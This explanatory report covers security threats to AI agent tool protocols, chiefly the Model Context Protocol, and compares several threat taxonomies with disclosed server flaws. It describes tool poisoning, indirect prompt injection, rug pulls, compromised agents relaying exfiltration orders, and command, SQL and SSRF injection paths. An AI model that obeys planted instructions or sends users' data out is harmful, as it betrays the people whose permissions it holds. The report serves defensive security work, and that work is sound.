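# Security threats to AI agent tool protocols, by phase and type of attacker

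## How do AI agents connect to outside tools, and whom must they trust?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling other software. The model by itself only produces text. To read a file, query a database or send an email, it needs a tool, which is a function in another program that the agent can call and whose output the model can read. A tool protocol is a shared set of rules for the messages agents use to discover and call tools. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024.

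In December 2025, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation. Engineers from competing firms now work on the standard together. In March 2026, for example, an interest group on tool labelling had members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Anthropic (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026). A major revision of the specification came out on 28 July 2026. With it, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) adopted a policy that a feature must keep working for at least twelve months after they mark it for removal, so older behaviour will stay in use for some time.

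On the day of that release, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month, four times the level at the start of the year, and over 950 servers in Claude's own directory. Neither download figure is a count of users, because automated builds download the same packages repeatedly.

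Counts of servers are even rougher. In the October 2025 revision of their academic survey, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found 26 public collections of servers, the largest of which claimed 26,404 entries. They then randomly sampled 300 entries from MCP.so, another large collection. Thirty were unrelated to the protocol except for having "MCP" in the title, and 18 were unfinished or unavailable, so about one in six was not a usable server.

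### What a tool protocol replaces

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an AI application to use an outside service usually wrote the connection by hand, with its own login, data conversion and error handling. Connecting five applications to twenty services could require a hundred such connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements the rules once, for a total of twenty-five implementations.

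There were partial solutions. OpenAI's function calling, from 2023, gave models a structured way to request a call, ChatGPT had plugins, and frameworks such as LangChain offered common interfaces for tools. But formats differed between platforms, so a plugin for one did not work on another. Hou and colleagues point out that agents in these frameworks could already choose tools themselves, but mostly from a list that a developer had fixed in advance.

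That fixed list had a security function because the application's developer had chosen each integration and shipped it in a release. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe a change from static integrations controlled by developers to dynamic systems driven by users. A user can now add a server to an application by editing a settings file, even if the developer has never heard of that server.

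### Hosts, clients and servers

Programmers at a small software company, for example, might connect their coding agent to three servers. A code-hosting server gives the agent access to the company's repositories and its public issue tracker, where customers report bugs. A database server queries the customer database. An email server, written by an independent developer whom nobody at the company has met, reads and sends mail from the support address.

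In MCP, the coding application is the host. A server is a program that offers tools over a connection, wherever it runs. The host creates a separate client to manage its connection to each server, so this host runs three clients. The architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) divides what servers offer into three kinds. Tools are functions that do something, such as running a query. Resources are data for the application to read, such as the layout of the database's tables. Prompts are reusable templates for working with the model, such as a set of worked examples of good queries.

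The company's database and email servers are local: the host starts each one as a process on the programmer's machine. The client and server exchange messages without a network, over standard input and output (STDIO), the streams that command-line programs use. Because the server is ordinary software on that machine, it can open any file the programmer can, unless someone restricts its access.

The code-hosting server is remote. The code-hosting firm runs it on its own machines, and many customers connect to it at once. Each message from a client travels as an HTTP request, the kind that web browsers send, and usually carries a token that identifies the user. The protocol's designers recommend obtaining tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password. A remote server cannot directly access the programmer's files, but its operator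 receives every argument that the agent sends and can replace the server program overnight without changing anything on the programmer's machine.

The programmers found the email server in a registry, a public directory from which users find and install servers. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2025) opened an official registry, in preview, in September 2025. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, each entry contains only metadata: the server's name, the location of its package or its web address, and the instructions for starting it. The packages are kept in general stores such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). The official registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name, but leaves code scanning to the package stores and downstream directories. A user can therefore learn from an entry which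 account published a server, but not whether the server is safe.

### One request, from connection to answer

Suppose a customer reports in the public issue tracker that her invoices will not load, and a programmer asks the agent to find the cause and reply to her.

When the host starts, it launches the two local servers and sets up its three clients. A client may first send a discovery request, and the server replies with the protocol versions and features it supports. This step is optional under the July 2026 revision because every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Under the previous version, from November 2025, the client and server began with a handshake, and a remote server could issue a session ID that the client had to include in every later request. The change also affects how attackers can target sessions and logins.

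Next, each client sends a `tools/list` request. The reply contains one entry per tool, with a name, an optional display title, a tool description and an input schema. The tool description is text the server supplies to tell the model what the tool does and when to use it. The schema formally defines the parameters the tool accepts and their types. The host merges the lists from all three servers and gives the result to the model, though a host with many servers may load tools only when they are needed. Tool names have to be unique only within one server, so if two of the company's servers both offer a tool called `search`, the host has to tell them apart, for example by adding its own prefix.

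The model now picks a tool by matching the text of the programmer's request to the text of the merged list. It outputs the tool's name and a set of arguments, here the tool that reads an issue and the issue's number. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, calls this arrangement "model-controlled". The page also warns that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" with the power to refuse a call. In internet standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, unlike MUST, which marks a requirement. One host may therefore ask the user before every call and another may almost never ask, without either violating a requirement.

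The host intercepts the model's output and routes it to the right client, which sends a `tools/call` request. The server then runs the function with whatever credentials it has. The code-hosting server uses the programmer's token, and the database server uses a password in a configuration file. The call therefore runs with the company's permissions, no matter whose words led the model to make it.

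Finally, the server returns a result, which is often text but may include images, audio or links. The host places it in the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next output. Here the result is the customer's complaint, word for word. With the complaint in its context, the model picks the query tool, receives some rows of her account, and picks the email tool, so one sentence from the programmer has led to three calls on three servers.

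A server can respond to a call with a question for the user, such as a request for confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. A server's tools can also change, so the tools in use a month after installation may not be the ones the programmers looked at when they installed them. A client may subscribe to notices of such changes, fetch the new list when a notice arrives, and pass the new descriptions to the model in the middle of a conversation.

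### Why free text is a security problem

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host must enforce this. The company's email server has no connection to the database. But the model's context contains the descriptions and results from all three servers, so content from one server can affect what the model does with another.

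Nothing in the protocol reliably separates text that the model should obey from text that it should only read. A database driver can send a query separately from its values, so that a value never runs as a command, but a language model takes in instructions and data as one sequence. Hosts can label a passage as tool output, and developers can train models to give such passages less authority, but this only makes mistakes less likely. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol say that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those that an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar event. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a guide from an industry group, puts this failure in its own threat category, separate from ordinary failures to check input.

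Attackers have two obvious places to put such instructions. Tool poisoning puts them in the tool's description or parameter text, which the model reads before it calls any tool. Indirect prompt injection puts them in data that the agent will read later, such as the complaint in the issue tracker.

The protocol's formal checks do not help much here. An input schema can establish that the recipient of an email is a string of characters, but not that it is the right recipient. Servers can also attach annotations to their tools, including four yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. A missing hint defaults to the cautious answer. But the server's developer sets these hints, and a hostile developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Clients therefore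 have to treat annotations as untrusted unless they already trust the server.

An agent can cause harm even when none of its servers is malicious. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, coined the name "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending information out. The company's agent has all three. The database server gives it customer records, the issue tracker gives it text from strangers, and the email server lets it send a message to anyone. Someone who plants a paragraph of instructions in the tracker might induce the agent to look up other customers' records and email them out, while all three servers work as their developers intended. The risk therefore depends on which tools are together in a session, as the maintainers also conclude,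 and inspecting any single server will not reveal it.

### The four phases of a server's life

Someone had to write and install the server before it could handle the request above, and someone will update it later. Hou and colleagues divide a server's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance, with four activities in each. Their scheme is useful because different people are in charge at different times. The company's email server can illustrate each phase.

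During creation, the independent developer defines the server's metadata (name, version, description), declares its capabilities, and writes the code that carries them out. The developer may also define slash commands, which are shortcuts users type to invoke a prompt. According to the survey, many of the known vulnerabilities start in this phase with vague declarations or careless code, although it gives no count at that point.

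During deployment, the server passes from the developer to the user. The developer releases a package and lists it in a directory. An installer, a package manager or a script puts the package on the programmer's machine. Someone then configures the environment, including credentials, network permissions and logging, and the host registers the server's tools so that the model can use them. At this point the company hands over the key to its support mailbox. Installation also determines too much, because most clients, as the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol concede, treat it as a sign that the user trusts the server and make no finer distinctions afterwards.

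The operation phase consists of intent analysis (working out which capability a request calls for), access to external resources, tool invocation and session management. Two of these need correcting against the official documents. Hou and colleagues place part of the intent analysis in the server, but in the specification the model on the host's side chooses the tool. The protocol has also had no sessions since July 2026. A server that needs to keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket or an open browser window, can return an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call. Continuity between calls then depends partly on the model copying the identifier correctly.

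Maintenance consists of version control, managing configuration changes, and auditing access and logs. The developer handles the versions, and whoever runs the server handles much of the rest. The company itself runs the local email server, and a small company may well have nobody who reads the logs. Each new version also repeats creation and deployment on a small scale, and the user usually gives it much less attention than the first.

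### Whom the company relies on

Some of the people below could harm the company only by being dishonest, but most could do it just as well by being careless.

| Who | What the company relies on them for |
|---|---|
| The model's developer | Training the model to follow the programmer and not the text in a tool's output |
| The host's maker | Asking for approval, enforcing permissions, keeping the three connections apart |
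| The maintainers of the specification and the SDKs | Sound rules, and sound code in the libraries that servers share |
| The developers of the three servers | Truthful tool descriptions, secure code, harmless updates |
| The authors of packages that those servers import | The same care, usually without any contact with the company |
| The operators of registries and package stores | Delivering what the developer published, and removing malicious entries |
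| The operator of the remote code-hosting server | Guarding tokens and data, and not altering the server to its users' harm |
| The operators of the login services | Issuing tokens to the right party, with no more access than the user granted |
| The email provider and the database's supplier | Secure services behind the servers |
| The company's own staff | Choosing servers, granting narrow permissions, reading approval prompts before accepting them |
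| Anyone whose text the agent reads | Not planting instructions in issues, customer records or incoming mail |

The staff have the hardest job in this list. The introduction to the Model Context Protocol specification describes the protocol as working through "arbitrary data access and code execution paths". Its first principle is that users must understand and explicitly consent to all data access and operations. The programmer with the invoice problem would have to understand three servers, the permissions of each, and what the model might do with them together.

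The people in the last row are the only ones the company did not choose. It picked its host and servers and could in principle drop any of them, but anyone with an account can write in a public issue tracker. Errico and colleagues list three types of adversary, starting with people who plant instructions in legitimate data, followed by suppliers of compromised servers and then the agent itself, which can do damage with its user's permissions even if nobody intends it to.

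## Who attacks, and in which phase does each attack begin?

In the October 2025 revision of their survey, Hou and colleagues describe 16 threats, sort them by attacker, and trace each one to the phase in which someone introduces the weakness. An April 2025 version had three phases instead of four, so papers that cite it may divide the phases differently.

| Attacker type | Threat | What happens | Phase of origin |
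|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious developer | Namespace typosquatting | A server's name imitates that of a trusted server | Creation |
| Malicious developer | Tool name conflict | Two tools share a name and the agent calls the wrong one | Creation |
| Malicious developer | Preference manipulation | A tool's description contains advertising that makes the model prefer it | Creation |
| Malicious developer | Tool poisoning | A tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model | Creation |
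| Malicious developer | Rug pull | A server becomes harmful after users have come to trust it | Creation |
| Malicious developer | Cross-server shadowing | One server's tool diverts or alters calls meant for another's | Creation |
| Malicious developer | Command injection or backdoor | Hidden code in the server runs an attacker's commands | Creation |
| External attacker | Installer spoofing | A tampered installer puts harmful software on the machine | Deployment |
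| External attacker | Indirect prompt injection | Data from outside contains instructions to the model | Operation |
| Malicious user | Credential theft | Someone copies stored keys or tokens | Operation |
| Malicious user | Sandbox escape | Someone gets past the limits meant to contain a server | Operation |
| Malicious user | Tool chaining abuse | Several harmless tools do something harmful together | Operation |
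| Malicious user | Unauthorized access | Someone uses a server without permission, for example through another person's session | Operation |
| Security flaw | Vulnerable version | A user installs, or goes back to, a version with known holes | Maintenance |
| Security flaw | Privilege persistence | Old credentials still work after an update | Maintenance |
| Security flaw | Configuration drift | Small changes to the settings add up to an unsafe setup | Maintenance |

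Malicious developers account for seven of the 16 threats, malicious users for four, security flaws for three and external attackers for two. Seven threats begin in creation, one in deployment, five in operation and three in maintenance. These are counts of threat categories, not of attacks, and they depend on how finely the threats are divided. Typosquatting, tool name conflicts and cross-server shadowing, for example, all rely at least partly on one name passing for another. Counting them as one threat would reduce the total for creation to five, the same as for operation.

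The type of attacker and the phase correspond closely. Every threat from a malicious developer begins in creation, every threat from a malicious user begins in operation, and every security flaw belongs to maintenance. Only external attackers appear in two phases. Real attacks don't always fit this pattern, and neither do some of the survey's own examples.

### Where the scheme breaks down

The fourth attacker type, security flaws, is the oddest because a flaw does not attack anyone. A server with a known flaw is harmless until somebody exploits it, and the paper does not specify who. With privilege persistence, that could be a former employee whose key still works after an update or a stranger who found the key, and a company would guard against them differently.

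Command injection has the opposite problem, because Hou and colleagues assign it an attacker when there may be none. They describe it as malicious logic planted in a server's code or in a package it depends on. More often the term refers to a programmer's mistake of letting unchecked input reach a command line. The Coalition for Secure AI uses it in this sense, and adds that developers wrongly assume input is safe once a language model has processed it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a confirmed flaw of this kind from July 2025, CVE-2025-6514, in the client-side package mcp-remote. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the machine that connected to it. The programmer who wrote the faulty code was not the attacker, and an attacker could exploit it without having written any of the package.

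A server's developer can also steal credentials. In the survey's demonstration of typosquatting, a look-alike code-hosting server makes the requested change and secretly takes the user's access token. Shen and colleagues describe a similar scenario in which a code-formatting server also searches nearby folders for passwords.

Tool chaining abuse is harder to assign to one type of attacker. The paper lists it under malicious users, yet says that it requires no malicious code and no bad intent on the user's part. In the paper's demonstration, the user asks for each step of the attack: reading a settings file, logging in to a database with the password in that file, and saving the users' records in a public folder. If the user had not asked for this, the most likely culprit would be an external attacker who had planted instructions in something the agent read.

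The paper warns against tying a threat rigidly to one phase, because a developer introduces tool poisoning in the creation phase but it takes effect in the operation phase. The paper therefore records the phase in which each threat originates, but not the phase in which it does harm. A defender needs both, because someone could have prevented the attack at its origin and might still notice it when it takes effect.

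Some of the origins the survey gives are also doubtful on its own evidence. It lists rug pulls under creation, but describes a developer who publishes a harmless news server and later pushes a harmful update, which would make the attack a maintenance problem. In the survey's demonstration, however, the server contains the harmful code from its first release and switches to it the second time the program starts. The difference matters to a defender. Pinning the package (accepting only the exact version the user approved) would block the pushed update, but not the built-in switch, because the package never changes.

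Credential theft and sandbox escape look misplaced too. The survey traces credential theft to local deployment, when users copy keys in plain text into settings files whose locations are easy to guess. Sandbox escape also depends on setup, because MCP itself cannot isolate a server and the limits come from how someone configures the machine. One of the survey's examples is a server on the user's own computer that requires no login, so a browser extension can connect to it and give it commands. If both threats move to deployment, that phase has three threats instead of one, and operation has three instead of five. Deployment, where a company's own staff make most of the decisions, then looks considerably more important than it does in the original count.

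The evidence behind the 16 threats is also thinner than the phrase "real-world case studies" in the abstract suggests. Hou and colleagues built their own servers to illustrate the risks and connected them to their own host in an isolated environment. They say they wanted to show feasibility and left success rates and differences between models to later work. In the tool poisoning demonstration, for example, the agent followed the hidden instructions, but the log shows that it failed to read the key file and that the upload was simulated, although the caption describes a leak. The demonstration is good evidence that a model can follow such instructions, but it doesn't show how often an attacker would get anything.

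### Dividing threats by remedy, control or kind of harm

Shen and colleagues started from the MCP specification instead of a list of attackers. They divided the system into four surfaces: the user's approval prompts, the client, the messages and the server. For each surface, they asked what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They compared the answers with existing lists of threats and merged duplicates. They say they kept only threats that someone had carried out, in a laboratory or in use. This left 38 categories as of March 2026, more than twice as many as in the survey.

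They sorted the 38 into five groups, so that threats needing the same kind of countermeasure would be together:

- manipulation of tool descriptions and names, which calls for checking and cleaning that text;
- prompt injection and other confusion of data with instructions, which calls for isolating outside data in the host;
- weak identity, trust and supply chains, which call for signatures and mutual authentication;
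- excessive permissions, poor approval prompts and agents that drift from the user's goal, which call for limits that software enforces while the agent runs;
- data theft and overuse of resources, which call for monitoring and quotas.

For an engineer deciding what to build, this grouping is more practical than a list of attackers. But many threats have more than one remedy, or a remedy that does not match their group. For example, signatures do nothing against the ordinary web flaws in the third group, though careful coding helps a lot. One of these flaws is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. The authors put SSRF in the third group when they explain the grouping, but in the second group in their table of definitions.

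They also list "resource content poisoning" and indirect prompt injection as separate threats, although both definitions describe instructions in outside data that a tool fetches. They group the first with threats whose remedy is to clean up tool descriptions, which would have no effect on a poisoned web page.

The rule that someone must have carried out each attack seems to be applied loosely. In the table of definitions, tool manifest reconnaissance, in which an attacker reads a server's list of tools to learn what it can do, has only one source. That source is a ranking of risks to programming interfaces that the OWASP foundation published in 2023, before MCP existed. Shen and colleagues also report that five security products together cover at most 18 of the 38 categories, but the categories in their table of products add up to ten.

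The Coalition for Secure AI approved a guide in January 2026 that names each of its 12 threat categories after the control that fails. The categories are authentication, access control, input checking, the boundary between data and instructions, data protection, integrity checks, session and transport security, network isolation, trust boundaries, resource limits, supply chain, and logging. A security team can use this list to inspect each control without first guessing who might attack. One threat may appear in several categories because several controls may have failed. For example, a "shadow" server, which someone in an organization runs without authorization, comes under integrity, network isolation, and supply chain.

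The guide's abstract mentions almost forty threats, but the numbered list has 34. The Coalition for Secure AI considers seven of them specific to MCP and another eight to be known threats that take a different or worse form in MCP. The remaining 19, more than half, are conventional, such as stolen tokens and programs that can be tricked into opening files outside the permitted folder. This breakdown is a useful corrective to papers that stress how new the dangers are. For instance, Shen and colleagues say that the rug pull has no counterpart in OWASP's lists, although their own comparison matches it to OWASP's supply-chain entries. The Coalition for Secure AI classes it as conventional.

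All of these schemes assume a security failure. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a December 2025 review by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, adds a second axis for safety. It defines security as protection against unauthorized access or changes, and safety as the avoidance of unintended harm. It applies both to integrity, confidentiality and availability, which gives six kinds of failure. For confidentiality, a malicious server that steals data is a security failure, while an over-broad tool that accidentally logs private records is a safety failure. For availability, an attacker who floods a server with requests causes a security failure, while an agent that gets stuck in a loop of tool calls causes a safety failure.

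This provides a suitable category for accidents, which the survey could only classify as security flaws. It helps less with classifying particular incidents because, as Gaire and colleagues point out, one kind of failure often leads to the other. For example, an attacker plants a document in a company's knowledge base, and the model then wrongly concludes that it has permission to delete a database. Their list of adversaries includes malicious developers, supply-chain attackers and insiders, but has no separate entry for an outsider who plants a document. They mention state-sponsored groups only as people who could in principle use the same techniques.

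### Do the phases carry over to other protocols?

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP with three protocols that connect agents to each other. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that one agent could hand tasks to another. Agents that use Agora negotiate their own message formats, and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents find and authenticate each other without a central authority.

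Several threats recur across protocols. The look-alike server in MCP resembles a threat in ANP, where agents describe their own abilities and a malicious one can claim a reputable identity or skills it lacks to attract work. Rug pulls threaten both MCP and A2A because both encourage agents to discover tools or partners at runtime and then rely on them. A problem specific to A2A is that it sets no strict limit on how long a token for a sensitive operation remains valid. Anbiaee and colleagues found few published security analyses of Agora and ANP, so a short list of known threats for either protocol doesn't mean it is safer.

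They recognize three sources of threat: malicious people, compromised agents and accidents. They don't describe attackers in more detail because they want to assess what a protocol allows, regardless of the attacker's skill. They identify 12 weaknesses, four each in the creation, operation and update phases. They rate each weakness's likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiply the two. A weakness with high likelihood (3) and medium impact (2) scores 6, which counts as high risk, while a score of 3 or 4 is medium. The likelihood depends largely on whether a protocol requires the relevant safeguard, makes it optional or lacks it. These ratings are expert judgements about designs. They did not use incident data because they considered the protocols too new, with too few public deployments.

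Anbiaee and colleagues have no deployment phase, so they put installer spoofing in creation. They put tool poisoning in operation, while Hou and colleagues put it in creation. This is partly because Anbiaee and colleagues classify weaknesses by the phase in which they are exposed, which is closer to the phase in which an attack takes effect. The two papers also define tool poisoning differently. For Anbiaee and colleagues, it is a misleading name or description that makes the model choose the wrong tool. Hou and colleagues have separate entries for that and use "tool poisoning" only for hidden instructions. Adding up counts from different papers therefore mixes different attacks.

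All five schemes also predate the July 2026 revision of MCP, which removed sessions from the protocol. The survey's demonstration of unauthorized access depends on a leaked session ID and uses an older way of streaming messages, which the maintainers had deprecated by June 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. Servers that still run older versions may be open to this attack, but the demonstration is weak evidence about how new ones can be attacked.

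### Six attackers and their phases

Separating attackers by the access they start with and recording both phases helps a company know whom to guard against.

| Attacker | Starting access | Phase of origin | Phase of effect | Typical gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious developer | An account for publishing packages or listing servers | Usually creation; deployment for a fake installer; maintenance for a harmful update | Deployment if code runs during installation, otherwise mostly operation | Stored credentials, files, control of the user's machine |
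| Hijacker of a maintainer's account | Someone else's right to publish a trusted package | Maintenance | Maintenance for users who update, deployment for new users, then operation | The same, from everyone who already relies on the package |
| Rogue server operator | The machine that runs a remote server, with the arguments and tokens that clients send to it | Creation, or maintenance if the operator turns hostile or loses control later | Operation | Data from calls, tokens, influence over how the agent uses other servers |
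| Author of outside content | A place to write that the agent will read | Operation | Operation | Private data within the agent's reach, actions in the user's name |
| Malicious user | A valid account on a shared server, or a way to reach one that lacks a login | Creation, deployment or maintenance, through someone else's mistake | Operation | Other users' data, wider permissions |
| Compromised agent | Its user's permissions, and any context it shares with other agents | Operation | Operation | Data and actions for whoever took it over, influence over further agents |

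The survey has no separate entry for account hijackers. They deserve one because they use an honest developer's account, so checking the developer's reputation will not reveal them. Gaire and colleagues describe a similar group, supply-chain attackers, who tamper with installers or issue rogue updates. Hou and colleagues classify people who publish fake installers as external attackers, but the first row here includes them because, like the others in that row, they distribute harmful software that they control.

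Malicious users' attacks also begin in a different phase from the one the survey assigns them. These users act during operation but usually exploit an earlier mistake, such as a missing check in the code, a key in a readable file, or a permission that should have ended with the last update. Whoever was in charge when the mistake was made is responsible for fixing it.

An agent becomes an attacker only after someone in one of the other rows compromises it. It is listed separately because it can then do damage that this person could not do directly. Shen and colleagues describe a chain of agents in which the first reads customer records and the second anonymizes them. An attacker who controls the first agent can have it tell the second to send the records out before removing the names, and the second agent complies.

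The table leaves out honest developers because they do not attack, although several of the attackers depend on their mistakes. It also leaves out network eavesdroppers. Shen and colleagues and the Coalition for Secure AI both include them, but properly configured encryption mostly prevents eavesdropping, as it does on the web.

Suppose a new version of the software company's email server starts sending a copy of every outgoing message to a stranger. To place this threat in the table, the company first needs to find out who published the new version. It might be the independent developer, who has turned hostile, or someone who has stolen the developer's password for the package store. The company cannot tell from the package itself, since both would publish it under the same name and from the same account. However, the developer can say whether the release was genuine, or the store's records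 may show an unfamiliar login. Suppose the password was stolen, which makes the attacker a hijacker.

The hijacker started with the right to publish the package. He had no access to the company's computers and needed none, because the programmers had installed the package months before and set it to update automatically. To find the phase in which the attack began, someone has to compare the new version with the old ones. If the code that copies the messages first appears in the new version, the attack began in the maintenance phase. If the code was there from the first version, set to run on a certain date or the second time the package started, the attack began in the creation phase, and the hijacker would no longer be the obvious suspect.

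The phase of effect depends on what the new code does and when. If it copied the programmers' files during the update, the harm would begin in maintenance. Here nothing happens until the agent next sends an email, so the attack takes effect in operation, possibly weeks after the update. The hijacker gains the company's correspondence with its customers and could probably also take the key to the support mailbox, because the server needs that key to work.

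The same update falls into different categories under the other schemes. The survey's nearest match is a rug pull by a malicious developer that originates in the creation phase, but all three parts of that description are questionable here. Shen and colleagues have two candidates, rug pull and supply chain compromise, though both are in the group that calls for signatures. The Coalition for Secure AI puts attacks through updates under network isolation, rug pulls under missing integrity checks, and packages compromised during distribution under supply chain. Gaire and colleagues would class the update as a security failure that affects confidentiality. Anbiaee and colleagues come closest to what happened, listing failure to verify an update's origin and integrity as a weakness in the update phase. But such verification would not have caught this hijacker if it checked only that the release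 came from the developer's account.

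## What security flaws do honest developers leave in servers and development kits?

An attacker can often exploit an honest developer's mistake in a server, or in an SDK that many servers share, without stealing a password. In most of the known mistakes, a value from outside reaches a powerful function, such as one that runs commands or opens files, without an adequate check. Security researchers call these taint-style flaws because they treat the outside value as tainted and trace it through the program. The four main kinds are all much older than AI agents.

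### Four old flaws, from input to harm

Suppose the company's email server has a tool that converts attachments to text. The tool inserts the attachment's name into a command and passes it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. In a shell, a semicolon ends one command and begins another. If an attacker sends an attachment whose name contains a semicolon followed by a second command, the server runs both commands with the permissions of the programmer who started it. This attack, called command injection, lets the attacker read the programmer's keys, install software or delete files.

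SQL injection does the same to a database. The company's database server might look up invoices by inserting a customer's name into a query written in the database language SQL. If the name contains a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the database treats the added SQL as part of the query. The attacker can then read, change or delete every customer's records, depending on what the server's account is allowed to do.

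Path traversal uses a file name to reach files outside the intended folder. The email server, for example, might save each attachment by adding its file name to the path of one folder. A path can include steps up to the parent folder, so a name with enough of these steps can lead anywhere on the machine. An attacker can then use a tool that reads files to see private ones, or a tool that writes files to replace a program or settings file, which may let the attacker run their own code.

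In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker cannot reach directly. Suppose the remote code-hosting server has a tool that fetches an image from a web address and attaches it to an issue. An outsider cannot reach the hosting firm's internal network, but the server can, and if the tool is given an internal address, it fetches the page and returns the contents. On a rented cloud machine, the most valuable target is often the metadata service, an internal address where programs get their credentials for the cloud account. The security firm Bishop Fox warns in *Otto Support* that a single mishandled address can lead to code running on a developer's laptop or a foothold in a cloud account.

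### Why an agent makes them easier to reach

In an ordinary web application, a developer decides which form fields feed a query, and a menu often limits the values a user can choose. In an agent, the model generates every parameter value from the text in its context. Whoever steers the model therefore chooses the values, whether that is the user or a stranger who posts in an issue tracker that the agent reads. The input schema usually accepts any string.

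Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, tested whether such values reach dangerous functions. Their program traced parameters through a server's source code to find these functions. A model then wrote requests for an agent connected to that server, while monitoring code recorded what reached the function. In bytebot, a popular program that lets an agent operate a desktop, the file-writing tool put the destination path into a shell command. A request to save a file to a crafted path gave the researchers full control inside the container, the isolated environment in which the program runs.

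The agents sometimes hindered the attacks by rewriting odd values into plausible ones, for instance by removing punctuation that made no sense in a file name. With the context-sync server, the automated search program needed eight rounds of rewording before an injected command ran with a visible effect. But developers cannot rely on these corrections, because they are only a tendency of the model and the program got past them. The experiments used requests addressed to the agent, so they are weaker evidence about instructions hidden in an issue or an email.

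An attacker may also bypass the agent and send requests directly to the server. The security-software company PortSwigger points out in *MCP server vulnerabilities* that an MCP server is a web API, which accepts requests from any client that can send them. If a remote server has no login, the attacker can set the parameters without a model rewriting them.

Anthropic's server for Git, which tracks versions of source code, had three flaws that an attacker could exploit through an agent. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reports that the startup Cyata found them and told Anthropic in June 2025. One let the attacker use a path outside the permitted folder, and another let them create repositories anywhere. The third was argument injection, in which the attacker can add an option that changes what a permitted command does but cannot start a new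 command. Cyata's researchers ran their own code by combining the Git server with a second server that writes files. Anthropic fixed the flaws in version 2025.12.18, about six months after the report, and TechRadar found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

### Akamai's review of official servers

The network and security company Akamai looked for such mistakes in about 300 official MCP servers. Its researchers built an AI-supported tool to examine how each server checks logins and permissions, what the server's own tools can do, and how it passes commands to the system behind it. They presented the results at two conferences in 2026 and described flaws in three servers, all connected to databases.

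The server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, had a security layer that checked the user's login, clearance level and query. But nothing checked the database name, which the query tool also took as a parameter. The server put this name in front of the query, so an attacker could insert SQL there. The query validator missed the injected SQL because it examined only the first part of the text. Anyone with access to a connected client could run SQL of their choice on the victim's database. The flaw (CVE-2025-66335) affects version 0.6 and earlier. Akamai reported it on 27 November 2025, and Apache issued a patch on 30 December.

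StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, accepted network connections from anywhere and had no login in version 1.1.0 and earlier. It checked only that a query began with SELECT, the SQL word for reading data. Anyone who could reach the server could read any table. This flaw, CVE-2026-49257, received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Akamai says it can allow a full takeover of the database, but the steps it describes show only unrestricted reading. StarTree added an optional login in October 2025, two weeks after Akamai first wrote to the company, but left the weak query check in the code.

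The third server manages databases on Alibaba's RDS cloud service. One of its components also has no login, so strangers can use its tool for searching an index of table structures. This would show them how a company has organized its data and help them plan a further attack. Alibaba classed the flaw (CVE-2026-9680) as "not applicable" and decided in November 2025 not to fix it. All versions remain affected, and Akamai has referred it to the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws.

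Only the Doris case is a clear SQL injection. The main mistake in the Pinot and Alibaba RDS cases is a missing login, and better parameter handling would have helped only partly. Three servers out of 300 also does not mean a flaw rate of 1 percent. Akamai calls the three "representative samples of a broader problem" but does not say how many alerts its tool raised or how many were false.

Akamai traces the problem to the freedom MCP gives developers in connecting a server to the system behind it. Meiri, who leads a security research group at the company, expects the July 2026 revision to leave even more of this work to them. MCP does give developers this freedom, but HTTP also leaves database queries to them. Even if a stricter MCP required a login, a programmer could still paste a parameter into a query.

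### The same SSRF flaw in five organizations

In May 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued that SSRF in MCP servers was a structural problem, and therefore predicted that teams that shared no code would all produce it. By October he could name five organizations that had fixed the flaw after his reports: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, checked the Google case against a published advisory and attributed the details of the others to Mohiuddin.

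Google's flaw was in its MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. According to Google's description in NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the toolbox did basic cleaning of parameters but followed redirects (replies that send a request on to another address) without restricting them or checking where they led. An attacker could craft a path that sent a request to an internal system. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10, with no reported exploitation. Its fix checks the address that a host name leads to and adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses. The advisory credits Mohiuddin.

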